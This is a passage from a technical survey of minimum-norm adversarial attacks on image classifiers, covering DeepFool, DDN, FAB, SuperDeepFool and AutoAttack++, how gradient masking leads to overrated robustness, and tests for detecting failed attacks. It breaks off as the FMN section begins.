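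The cause is the same as in the invented example. DeepFool's median was 2.9 times the best-of-three median on the PGD-trained model, but only 1.6 times on the DDN-trained one. On CIFAR-10, its median was too large by a factor of 3.5 on the undefended Wide ResNet, 1.65 on the PGD-trained model and 1.4 on the DDN-trained one. These results contradict Rony and colleagues' remark that DeepFool seems to do worse against adversarially trained models. On the small undefended CIFAR-10 network described earlier, DeepFool's median was only 14% above DDN's. No fixed correction factor would be reliable, since neither the dataset nor the training method predicts the error.

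An attack that exaggerates robustness can also hide some of the benefit of a defence. On CIFAR-10, PGD training appears to add 26 points when measured with DeepFool (from 38.3% to 64.7%), but it adds 56 points when measured with the best of three attacks (from 0.1% to 56.1%).

DDN and the Carlini and Wagner attack both rank the models correctly, though neither always finds the smallest perturbation. On the PGD-trained MNIST model, robust accuracy is 2.6 points above the best-of-three figure when measured with DDN and 5.7 points above it when measured with Carlini and Wagner. The best-of-three figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a fourth attack could lower it.

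### Pooling layers

Uneven errors can also mislead researchers about what makes a network robust. A pooling layer replaces each small block of neighbouring values with a single value, such as the largest (max-pooling). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each with and without pooling layers, and measured the median ℓ2 perturbation.

| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling |
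|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

On ResNet-18, max-pooling more than doubles the distance according to DeepFool, but adds only about 30% according to SuperDeepFool, which found the smallest perturbations. (The paper describes the effects as up to 50% for DeepFool, 9% for DDN and 4% for SuperDeepFool. These appear to be differences between the medians, not relative changes.)

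DeepFool greatly exaggerates the robustness gained from pooling, but some of the gain is real. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 1.1% without pooling and 17.2% with it. At the usual limit of 8/255, both networks had a robust accuracy of 0%, so a fixed-budget test at that ε would have missed the difference.

DeepFool's median perturbation was 2.5 times SuperDeepFool's on the ResNet-18 without pooling and 4.3 times on the one with pooling. Curvature does not obviously explain the increase. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation, so it should do better on a less curved network, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the network with pooling was less curved.

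### Gradient masking

In all these comparisons, one attack found smaller perturbations than another using gradients from the same network, so the gradients were useful and the weaker attack used them poorly. Gradient masking is a different problem, in which the model's gradients do not lead towards nearby adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) distinguishes masking from true robustness geometrically. A truly robust model's boundary is further from the input, whereas a masked model's gradient points the wrong way. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree.

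The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows how far a robustness score can be from the true robustness. The classifier's score is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5$, and the input (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.2 from the boundary. Suppose a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying. Small changes to a pixel now leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. DeepFool divides by zero, DDN has no direction to follow, and nothing moves the Carlini and Wagner attack away from the original image. But if the pixels fall just below 0.45 and 0.35, they round to 0.4 and 0.3, and the score becomes −0.1. A perturbation of about 0.158 is now enough, instead of 0.2, so the defence has made this input easier to attack even though it stops all three attacks.

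An attacker can avoid this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (3, 4) again. DeepFool steps to (0.38, 0.34), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3), and the label changes.

Poor minimisation and masking therefore need different remedies. More steps or a better optimiser can correct the first. Masking can defeat every gradient-based attack at once, so even the best of several may be badly wrong, and their agreement proves little. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of unhelpful gradient:

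- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients depend on randomness in the model when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use.

The paper also gives two signs of healthy gradients: iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, and gradient-based attacks beat those that use no gradients.

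Masking can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on ballot papers that often assigned full confidence to their predictions after training. Floating-point arithmetic then reduced their gradients to zero, and a modified loss overcame the problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in models that are differentiable throughout, with no operation like rounding.

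### Six tests for a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) turns the common causes of attack failure into automatic tests. Most of these tests, though written for fixed-budget attacks, also apply to minimum-norm attacks.

| Failure | Test | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EoT) |
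| Lost success | The search passes through an adversarial image but returns one that is not adversarial | Keep the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss is still falling by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
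| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on perturbation size | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third failure in the PGD code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. DDN avoids it by returning the adversarial image with the smallest perturbation found during the search.

For a minimum-norm attack, the last test needs no extra run, because it only checks whether the success rate is below 100%. DeepFool succeeded on 91.6% of images for the PGD-trained MNIST model and 94.3% for the DDN-trained one. These rates were a sign that something was wrong, but they couldn't be used to determine how large the error was.

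Pintor and colleagues then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, applied fixes based on the tests, and ran two versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each figure is the percentage of 100 images still classified correctly.

| Defence | Original attack | Better AutoPGD version | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest outputs of each layer) | 67 | 28 | 9 |
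| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on nearby decisions | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection (adds a "reject" class) | 75 | 2 | 3 |

The ensemble's developers had attacked it with ten steps, and increasing the number to 100 was alone enough to reduce its accuracy from 48% to zero. The attack on the k-winners-take-all network needed more steps, a correction to the code and an average over 2,000 random points. AutoPGD matched or nearly matched the corrected attacks on four defences, but the other three kept substantial accuracy against it.

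The JPEG defence's original evaluators attacked it with DeepFool. They could not differentiate through the compression, so they ran DeepFool on the network without it and then tested the resulting images on the defended model, which kept 74% accuracy (85% according to the paper's appendix). DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so a slight change to the image or the model can restore the correct label. Its perturbations failed here because they were small and computed on the undefended network. Pintor and colleagues instead used BPDA and PGD to maximise the model's confidence in the wrong label.

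The researchers chose most of the defences because earlier work had already broken them, so these results show that the tests can detect known mistakes. The tests raised no warnings on two sound evaluations, of an undefended network (0%) and an adversarially trained one (48%). False alarms are harder to judge. The dead-end test also flagged all six of the more recent robust models the researchers examined, but they did not run an improved attack on those models, so nobody can tell from the warnings how much the scores would fall. The researchers also caution that passing every test does not prove a model robust, just as passing software tests does not prove a program free of bugs.

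### Overrated defences since 2024

Evaluators have made such mistakes for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and that researchers later broke thirteen more with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

A recent example is "Ensemble everything everywhere", which classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reduced this in stages. Running PGD for 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. Attacking a copy that averaged the layers' predictions, then transferring the images to the real model,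 lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the model's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of inputs, so it was too weak to support the original claim.

Their own first version contained the opposite mistake. A bug let perturbations reach up to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look weaker than it was. They corrected the results and recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

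Diffusion purification is another defence whose scores fell when researchers re-evaluated it. It adds noise to an image and uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the developers of one such defence, DiffPure, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a later evaluation with full gradients found about 46.84%. Approximate gradients are one source of error here. *NADD* (2026) notes that a less computationally demanding method of calculating them can overstate robust accuracy. A third evaluation found 16.8% with the randomness controlled, but a real attacker may not know which random numbers the model will draw. The result still supports the conclusion of *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) that these defences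 depend on randomness to evade attacks more than on removing perturbations.

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" partner. If the dummy for "cat" has the highest logit, the model still answers "cat". AutoAttack tries to push the true class's logit below at least one other, and the dummy's logit is the easiest to raise, so the final answer often stays the same. DAWA lowers both logits together. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack, but 32.01% under DAWA with 100 steps and 29.52% with 1,000. DeepFool and DDN would probably fail in the same way if an evaluator ran them on all the logits and treated the dummy as a different label.

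Some suspicious defences hold up under attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One showed classic gradient masking, but those that produced realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under several adaptive attacks. Attacks using the true gradients usually worked about as well as those using any approximation, which is evidence against masking, although this became less clear at larger perturbations.

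### When a cheap estimate is enough

The adversarial examples that a weak attack finds are still valid. If DeepFool leaves 38.3% accuracy at ε = 0.5, then perturbations of that size or smaller can fool the model on at least 61.7% of the images. This is enough to refute a claim that the model has 70% robust accuracy, but it cannot confirm a claim of 35%, because a stronger attack could lower the accuracy further.

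Comparisons between models need a further condition. Let $a$ and $b$ be two models' true median distances, with $b$ the larger, and suppose the attack's medians are $c_a$ and $c_b$ times too large. The attack orders the models correctly when $c_a a < c_b b$, or

$$\frac{c_a}{c_b} < \frac{b}{a}.$$

The attack can be very inaccurate and still satisfy this, provided its errors differ less than the models do. Using the best-of-three medians from Rony and colleagues in place of the true ones, DeepFool passes three of these four comparisons:

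| Less robust and more robust model | $b/a$ | $c_a/c_b$ for DeepFool | DeepFool's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: undefended, PGD-trained | 4.75 | 2.10 | Right |
| CIFAR-10: PGD-trained, DDN-trained | 1.40 | 1.20 | Right |
| MNIST: undefended, PGD-trained | 1.31 | 0.57 | Right |
| MNIST: PGD-trained, DDN-trained | 1.39 | 1.77 | Wrong |

DeepFool is thus accurate enough to distinguish an undefended CIFAR-10 network from an adversarially trained one, whose median distance is almost five times as large. It is risky for comparing two defences that differ by 40%, since it gave the right result in one such comparison and the wrong result in the other. An evaluator cannot determine $c_a$ and $c_b$ from DeepFool alone, but can estimate them by running a more accurate attack on a sample of images from each model. If the gradients are masked, these estimates may be wrong too.

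A fast attack can also save computation without affecting the final score. To measure robust accuracy at one ε, an evaluator can run DeepFool first, then run the slower attack only on images for which DeepFool found no adversarial example within ε. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.5, this would remove 35.3% of the images, including those the model misclassified from the start. On the PGD-trained MNIST model at ε = 1.5, it would remove only 6.9%, so the slower attack would still have to run on nearly all the images.

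## Later attacks that steer towards the nearest boundary point

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, and its steps do not pull the perturbation back towards the original image. Two later attacks keep DeepFool's linear approximation and add such a pull. Croce and Hein's FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, applies the pull gradually over about a hundred iterations. SuperDeepFool applies it all at once and usually finishes within five or six iterations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first described SuperDeepFool in *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) and presented the final version at NeurIPS in 2024.

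### How FAB takes a step

Let $x_0$ be the original image and $x_i$ the current one. FAB picks the class $s$ whose linearised boundary is nearest to $x_i$, by the same rule as DeepFool. With $f'_s$ and $w'_s$ again standing for the differences in logits and in gradients between class $s$ and the true class, that boundary is the hyperplane

$$\pi_s = \{\, z : f'_s + w_s'^{\top} (z - x_i) = 0 \,\}.$$

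For any image $x$, FAB can find the closest point on this hyperplane that still has valid pixel values:

$$P(x) = \arg\min_z \|z-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \in \pi_s, \;\; z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The exact solution takes about as much work as sorting the pixels. If the hyperplane does not cross the valid range, FAB moves to the corner of the range nearest to it. DeepFool computes each step without the range limits and clips the pixels afterwards, which can leave the image short of the boundary. For example, the two-pixel classifier $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5$ gives an image at (0.95, 0.05) a score of 0.55. DeepFool's step leads to (0.884, −0.038). Clipping the second pixel to 0 leaves a score of 0.152, and each further clipped step removes only 36% of what remains. FAB's projection reaches the boundary in one step, at (0.833, 0).

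FAB computes the projection twice, once from the current image and once from the original:

$$\delta_i = P(x_i) - x_i, \qquad \delta_0 = P(x_0) - x_0 .$$

The next image is a weighted average of the two results, clipped to the valid range:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{clip}\big[(1-\alpha)(x_i + \eta\,\delta_i) + \alpha\,(x_0 + \eta\,\delta_0)\big], \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{\|\delta_i\|_p}{\|\delta_i\|_p + \|\delta_0\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right).$$

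With $\alpha = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, this is DeepFool's step, apart from the exact projection. The α term pulls the iterate towards the original $x_0$. Its weight is small when $x_i$ is close to the boundary, because the linear approximation holds near $x_i$ but may be poor as far away as $x_0$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein cap this weight at $\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$. They set η to 1.05, which lengthens both projections by 5% and helps the attack cross the boundary.

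If the new image is misclassified, FAB records it when it is the closest so far and then moves 10% of the way back to the original, to $0.1\,x_0 + 0.9\,x_{i+1}$. The search resumes from there instead of stopping. After the last iteration, FAB refines the best image found, $x_{\text{out}}$, by a search along the line to the original. Writing $h$ for the wrong class's logit minus the true class's, the search estimates where $h$ reaches zero:

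$$x' = x_{\text{out}} - \frac{h(x_{\text{out}})}{h(x_{\text{out}}) - h(x_0)}\,(x_{\text{out}} - x_0).$$

It then replaces whichever end of the line lies on the same side of the boundary as $x'$, and repeats this three times at the cost of three forward passes. (The printed formula has a plus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint.)

The correction is gradual in the curved example, $f = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$ with the input at the origin. DeepFool returned a perturbation of length 0.912, while the true minimum is 0.690. FAB's first step is DeepFool's step lengthened by 5%, to (0.84, 0.42). Its first seven iterations give perturbations of length 0.939, 0.785, 0.773, 0.756, 0.743, 0.733 and 0.725, and a final search at that point would give 0.717. After these iterations the direction is still 18 degrees off, and each iteration removes about 12% of the remaining angle.

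### The cost of many classes

Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration of FAB, so 100 iterations from each of ten starting points take 3,000 passes per image. (The extra starting points are random points around the original image, at half the distance of the best perturbation so far.) But this count treats the gradients of all the logits as a single backward pass. FAB needs all of these gradients to find the nearest boundary, so its computation and memory grow with the number of classes. For one 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, the gradients of 1,000 logits fill about 600 megabytes.

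Croce and Hein therefore added a targeted version, which always projects onto the boundary with one chosen class and needs only the gradient of a single logit difference. Any misclassification still counts as a success. The first run targets the second most likely class, and each restart targets the next most likely. This version almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the original was almost always better on MNIST.

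The class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary, so ranking targets by logit brings back the problem that DeepFool's distance rule solved. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) choose targets by assuming that the network is almost linear around the image, then run a fixed-budget attack on them. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their attack was five times faster than AutoAttack and fooled the network on the images that AutoAttack did, plus some others.

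### How much FAB gained

Croce and Hein tested FAB on six small networks, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network was trained normally, one with ℓ∞ adversarial training and one with ℓ2 adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, averaged over five values of ε per network. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. LRA is a computationally intensive attack that searches the linear pieces of a ReLU network.

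| Attack | All six networks | Without the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network | That network alone, at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1 | 49.2 | 91.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 45.1 | 40.9 | 64.4 |
| PGD, 100 starts | 44.9 | 43.0 | 57.8 |
| LRA | 37.0 | 40.3 | 3.2 |
| FAB, 10 starts | 36.4 | 40.0 | 1.8 |
| FAB, 100 starts | 35.6 | 39.6 | 0.2 |

FAB clearly improves on DeepFool everywhere. Its 9.5-point lead over the Carlini and Wagner attack shrinks to 1.3 points when one network is excluded. Restarts matter a great deal on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, where a single start left 15.6% accuracy at ε = 2.

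FAB's speed also depends on the number of starts. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds with ten starts and 12,093 with 100, while the Carlini and Wagner attack took 3,691. The 100-start version gave the best results but took more than three times as long as the attack it was meant to replace, even though Croce and Hein had given that attack an unusually long search with 40 values of $c$.

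FAB's results in ℓ∞ are more mixed. On average it left slightly lower accuracy than PGD, 45.5% against 46.1%, but on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.35 it left 23.8%, compared with 13.8% for PGD and 11.7% for another fixed-budget attack. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, PGD was better on average in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and FAB was better in ℓ1.

Croce and Hein also describe FAB as resistant to gradient masking, but they prove only that its output stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. This property helps against some defences. On one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million and choosing a better step size reduced that to 2.5%, while FAB reached 0.3% with no adjustment. A defence that rounds its inputs would still stop FAB,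 because its gradient is zero however the logits are scaled.

FAB did less well in an independent test by Cinà and colleagues, which allowed every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes. It did not make the top five in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. They also found that some FAB code computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

### SuperDeepFool: one projection onto the normal

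SuperDeepFool starts by running ordinary DeepFool until the label changes, at a point $\tilde{x}$. It then computes the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, which is the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's. Calling this direction $w$, it keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\; w .$$

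This multiplies the perturbation's length by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the old perturbation and $w$. If the model still misclassifies $x$, the attack ends. Otherwise, DeepFool starts again from $x$.

In the curved example, DeepFool's step ends at (0.8, 0.4), where $w$ points along (1, 1.3). The projection is

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.4 \times 1.3}{1 + 1.3^2}\,(1,\ 1.3) = (0.491,\ 0.638),$$

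which has length 0.805 and is still misclassified. A line search shortens it to 0.694, within 0.6% of the true minimum of 0.690. One projection has turned the perturbation from 33 degrees off the right direction to 7 degrees off.

SuperDeepFool and FAB are closely related. If $\tilde{x}$ lies exactly on the boundary and no pixel has hit its limit, the formula above gives the same point as FAB's projection of the original image, $P(x_0)$. FAB gives that point at most a tenth of the weight, whereas SuperDeepFool moves all the way to it. If $\tilde{x}$ has overshot the boundary, the two points differ because FAB's formula also corrects for the overshoot. At (0.8, 0.4), FAB's formula would give a perturbation of 0.707 before any line search.

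Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues considered a whole family of attacks, SDF(m, n), which alternate $m$ DeepFool steps with $n$ projections. They compared them on a small CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Gradients | Median ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.15 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 22 | 0.13 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 26 | 0.14 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 30 | 0.11 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 32 | 0.10 |

Here ∞ means that DeepFool runs until the label changes. They chose SDF(∞, 1), which they call SuperDeepFool. They speculate that a projection shortens the perturbation and so tends to move the perturbed point back from the boundary, which means several projections in a row can undo DeepFool's progress. Reaching the boundary first guarantees a misclassified point to improve on.

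### What the propositions leave open

The paper proves results about the algorithm's two halves separately. Proposition 1 shows that DeepFool's steps reach the boundary under the local conditions described earlier. Proposition 2 shows that repeating the projection on its own multiplies the perturbation's length by $\cos\theta$ each time, so either the angle $\theta$ tends to zero or the perturbation shrinks to nothing. Neither outcome places the end point on the boundary. Proposition 3 is the theorem mentioned earlier about the gradient's direction close to the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three propositions covers the alternation between DeepFool and the projection.

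A rough calculation shows when the alternation should work. Suppose DeepFool ends at a boundary point a short distance $t$ to one side of the nearest one, which is at distance $R$ from the image. If the boundary has curvature $\kappa$, its normal turns by about $\kappa t$ between the two points. The projection moves a distance of about $R$ from the image along the turned normal, so it ends about $\kappa R t$ to the side of the nearest point. Each projection therefore multiplies the sideways error by roughly $\kappa R$. On a flat boundary $\kappa$ is zero, so one projection is enough. In the curved example $\kappa R$ is 0.18, which is why a single projection worked so well.

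If the boundary bends away from the image, κ is negative and the projection overshoots the nearest point. If $\kappa R$ is below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last. The flipped-sign example, $f = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 + x_2^2$, has $\kappa R \approx -1.8$. DeepFool reaches the boundary at distance 1.013, the projection lands back in the original class, and the next DeepFool run reaches the boundary on the other side of the nearest point, at distance 1.015. The attack then alternates between two boundary points, both about 1.015 away, although the minimum distance is 0.959. The algorithm as printed stops only when a projected point is misclassified, so here it would never stop. An implementation needs an iteration limit and should keep the closest misclassified point it finds. FAB avoids the repeated overshooting by giving the pull a small weight. On the same function, it reaches a distance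 of 0.970 in five iterations and keeps improving.

It is unclear how often this happens on real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite evidence that decision boundaries near images have little curvature on average, which would favour the full projection.

### SuperDeepFool's results

The next table gives median ℓ2 norms from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, with the number of gradient computations in parentheses. FMN extends DDN's approach to other norms, and ALMA adjusts a penalty weight while it runs. The MNIST network was trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), a method that makes robustness provable.

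| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | MNIST, IBP-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
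| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) | – (90,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool used less than twice as many gradient computations as DeepFool and cut the median perturbation size by a factor of about three on the standard ImageNet network and almost four on the MNIST one. The networks in the table are convolutional. On a vision transformer, DeepFool reached a median of 0.29 with 19 gradients, and SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 with 32.

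The MNIST network is the hardest test. On it, ALMA found perturbations 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's but used about twenty times as many gradients. Only these two attacks succeeded on every image. FMN's median perturbation was also slightly smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but it succeeded on only 89% of the images. Cutting the iterations from 1,000 to 100 lowered FMN's success rate to 68% and made ALMA's median about four times as large. An evaluator using ALMA or FMN has to guess how many iterations a network needs, whereas SuperDeepFool runs until it meets its own stopping condition.

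The evidence that SuperDeepFool is fast is stronger than the evidence that it is the most accurate. On the standard ResNet-50, its perturbations measure 0.09, against 0.10 for three other attacks. Because these figures are rounded to two decimals, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to over 20%, and the paper gives no error bars. In a separate comparison on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with a line search added to every attack, ALMA had a smaller median perturbation than SuperDeepFool on one network (0.71 against 0.73), and DDN tied with SuperDeepFool on two.

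The choice of iteration budgets also helps SuperDeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they ran the four fixed-length attacks (DDN, FAB, FMN and ALMA) for 100 and 1,000 iterations and reported the best performance. Yet they report the 100-iteration run for all four on CIFAR-10 and for ALMA on ImageNet. More iterations seldom make these attacks worse, so "best" presumably took computation into account, and longer runs might have closed some of the gaps. The gradient counts for FAB are also hard to reconcile. On MNIST, 1,000 iterations count as 10,000 gradients, or one per class per iteration, but on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, 100 iterations count as 100 gradients.

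Running times, which avoid the counting problem, support the claim of speed. On the standard WRN-28-10, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds and FMN, the next fastest attack in the comparison, took 1.42. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the times were 2.93 and 10.25 seconds. SuperDeepFool also had the smallest median perturbation on that network, 1.19 against 1.22 for ALMA.

All of these figures come from the attack's developers. Cinà and colleagues did not include SuperDeepFool in their benchmark, and neither did Scionis and colleagues in 2026. Cinà and colleagues ranked DDN first among ℓ2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with DDN's poor results in the table above. SuperDeepFool's place in the ranking is uncertain until someone tests it under the same rules as the other attacks.

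### AutoAttack++

A fast minimum-norm attack can also speed up a fixed-budget evaluation. AutoAttack runs two versions of AutoPGD, then FAB, then the gradient-free Square attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the targeted version of AutoPGD took most of the computation. They replaced it with at most ten iterations of SuperDeepFool and named the result AutoAttack++. The table compares the two ensembles on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

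| Network | AutoAttack: robust accuracy | AutoAttack++: robust accuracy | AutoAttack: gradients | AutoAttack++: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| 2 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
| 6 | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

AutoAttack++ used 23% to 65% fewer gradients. On the fourth network it was weaker, overstating robust accuracy by at least 0.8 points. This can happen because an ensemble with one attack removed misses any adversarial examples that only that attack could find.

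The results for networks 5 and 6 look too good. A drop of about four points means AutoAttack missed about 40 images in every 1,000, but the paper also reports that SuperDeepFool and targeted AutoPGD differed on only a handful of images in a sample of 1,000. Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 other CIFAR-10 networks at the same limit, with up to 12,000 passes per image, and never got more than 1.5 points below AutoAttack. Someone should rerun the attacks on these two networks before anyone relies on the figures.

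The paper also tests a safer arrangement, which runs SuperDeepFool first and then runs all four of AutoAttack's original attacks only on the images SuperDeepFool fails to break. This was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack alone and no weaker.

### Other norms and targets

SuperDeepFool is mainly an untargeted ℓ2 attack. For ℓ∞, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replace the projection with

$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_1}\; \text{sign}(w).$$

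On a CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, the median ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.043 for DeepFool, 0.038 for FAB, 0.035 for FMN and 0.027 for this version of SuperDeepFool. In another experiment in the same paper, on what appears to be the same network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 45% at 6/255, or 0.0235. The true median therefore cannot be above 0.0235, so even SuperDeepFool's figure is too large.

A targeted version found smaller perturbations than DDN (a median of 0.22 against 0.25) using a quarter as many gradients, but it failed on 1.8% of the images, and the researchers do not know why. The swinging in the flipped-sign example is one possible cause. The researchers also note that a user cannot give the attack a fixed budget, since stopping it early may leave no adversarial image. It also depends on informative gradients, and they consider geometric attacks harder to adapt to a particular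 defence than attacks such as PGD, where one can change the loss.

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard developed SparseFool in 2018 to find perturbations that change few pixels. It uses DeepFool to find a boundary point, treats the boundary there as flat, and changes one component of the input at a time, starting with the one that has the most effect, until the input crosses the boundary. SparseFool is very fast but not accurate in ℓ1. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ1 limit of 4, Croce and Hein's own implementation of SparseFool reduced accuracy to 58.6%, while FAB with 100 starts reduced it to 22.4%.

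### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on DeepFool itself has been modest. In *Improved DeepFool*, Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues (2025) tried several changes to the step and added a refinement stage that adjusts the last step by ever smaller amounts until the image is just across the boundary. On a ResNet-50 with small ImageNet images, the refinement made the mean perturbation 23% smaller but took 2.6 times as long. Part of the extra time is avoidable, because the refinement halves its search interval 39 times when about ten would be enough. Shortening every step by a factor of 1.3 made the perturbation 13% smaller and took 17% more time. The two changes together made it 29% smaller.

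The variants designed for speed made the opposite trade-off. One modelled on the Adam optimiser was 22% faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were almost five times as large. Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared their variants only with the original DeepFool. None of their changes pulls the perturbation back towards the original image. SuperDeepFool's developers report a far larger gain from a single projection.

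*MiniFool* (2025) has a similar name to DeepFool but uses a different method. It attacks classifiers of physics data, where each feature has a known measurement uncertainty. It uses a general-purpose minimiser to balance the classifier's score against the size of the changes, measured in units of that uncertainty. It is slower than many other attacks.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used DeepFool's distance formula in a different kind of attack. They turned AutoPGD into a minimum-norm attack that sets its starting radius for each image from the formula's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.

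## Later attacks that adapt the radius or the penalty

FAB and SuperDeepFool build on DeepFool's linear approximation. Several other attacks change how DDN or the Carlini and Wagner attack controls the size of the perturbation. DDN multiplies its radius by 0.95 or 1.05 at every step, and the Carlini and Wagner attack repeats the whole minimisation with different penalty weights. The newer attacks adjust the radius or the weight separately for each image during a single run.

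### FMN, a revision of DDN

Pintor and colleagues designed their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) around the same two operations as DDN. A gradient step changes the perturbation, and a simple rule changes the radius ε. At step $k$, FMN computes the gradient $g$ of the margin $m$ (the true class's logit minus the highest of the others) at the current image. It then sets the radius:

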